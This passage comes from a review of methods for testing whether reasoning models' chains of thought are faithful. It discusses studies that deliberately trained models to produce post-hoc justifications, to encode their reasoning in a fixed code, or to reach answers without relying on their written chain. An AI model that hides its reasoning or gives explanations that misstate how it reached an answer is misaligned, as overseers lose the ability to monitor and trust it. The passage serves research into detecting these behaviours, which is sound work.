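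Guessing would get half of such pairs right, for a score of 0.50. Only paraphrasing scored above 0.50 for both models on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the eight comparisons. Filler scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B on simple facts but 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B on the same questions. On StrategyQA, no measure was significantly better than guessing.

Zaman and Srivastava also report that measures with continuous scores do much better than those that only record whether the answer changed. On simple facts, the continuous version of filler scored 0.82 for Qwen, while the yes/no version scored 0.008. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. A yes/no measure gives both explanations the same score whenever neither replacement changes the answer, so it fails nearly every pair without scoring the wrong explanation higher.

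The ground truth in this test is also limited. The test shows which explanation matches the facts a model was given, but only if the edit worked, and in the analogy task it often seems not to have. It doesn't show that the model used the explanation to reach its answer. A model could answer "no" directly from the edited fact, in which case a measure of dependence should give both explanations a low score.

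Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to use their chains badly in three ways:

- Post-hoc reasoning: the prompt reveals the answer, and the model learns to write a normal solution anyway.
- Encoded reasoning: a fixed code replaces numbers and key words in the chain.
- Internalised reasoning: the chain comes from a different kind of problem, but the model must still give the right answer.

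Removing the chain should have little effect in the first case, paraphrasing it should do the most damage in the second, and replacing it with irrelevant reasoning should have little effect in the third. Liu and colleagues report that three measures based on these interventions could distinguish the models.

Each measure divides the difference between two log-probabilities by the negative of their sum, which makes the denominator positive. Like the CMI, it can give a high score to a small effect. The score is 0.83 when removing the chain lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, but only 0.62 when the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

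The training also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, because a model that sees the answer in the prompt may still copy it from the end of its own chain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how much a healthy model's answer truly depends on its chain, so they use the model before this training as their baseline.

Artificial faults may also differ from natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer, then trained simple classifiers to recognise the resulting chains from the models' hidden states. The classifiers worked on similar chains from all seven models, but did not carry over to chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on hint-induced chains carried over better, though only in some combinations of model and task.

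A stricter test could compare two versions of a model that differ in what they are able to use. The first would answer from the text of the chain alone, without access to the question or to hidden states computed from the question. The second would never be able to attend to the chain. Training both on the same chains, to similar accuracy, would prevent a measure from separating them by length or difficulty. Every valid measure should rank the first version as more dependent on the chain than the second.

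Ordinary models fall between these extremes, so the test would also need a model with both routes available. A marker in the prompt could switch off one route for each question. If the chain was the only route for 30% of questions in one test and 60% in another, a useful measure should give a higher average in the second and identify the questions where the chain was needed. Neither Zaman and Srivastava nor Liu and colleagues tested the CMI, so it has not yet been put through even the simpler versions of this check.
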